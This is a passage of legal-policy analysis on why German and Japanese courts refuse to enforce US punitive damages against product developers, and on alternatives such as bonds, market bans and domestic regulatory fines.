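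The weak point of this case is its effect on competition, as Vanleenhove noted. When an American developer pays punitive damages that a rival in Osaka escapes, the refusal to enforce them effectively subsidizes the rival at the expense of American victims. A bond or a market ban that applied to all developers would remove most of that advantage without requiring a Japanese court to act.

Germany and Japan could also give their regulators clear power to fine a developer for harm that its product causes abroad. A public authority would impose the fine under domestic law, with the procedural protections that German judges found missing from US punitive damages in 1992. A victim in Ohio would receive none of the fine, but she could still enforce her award of compensation.
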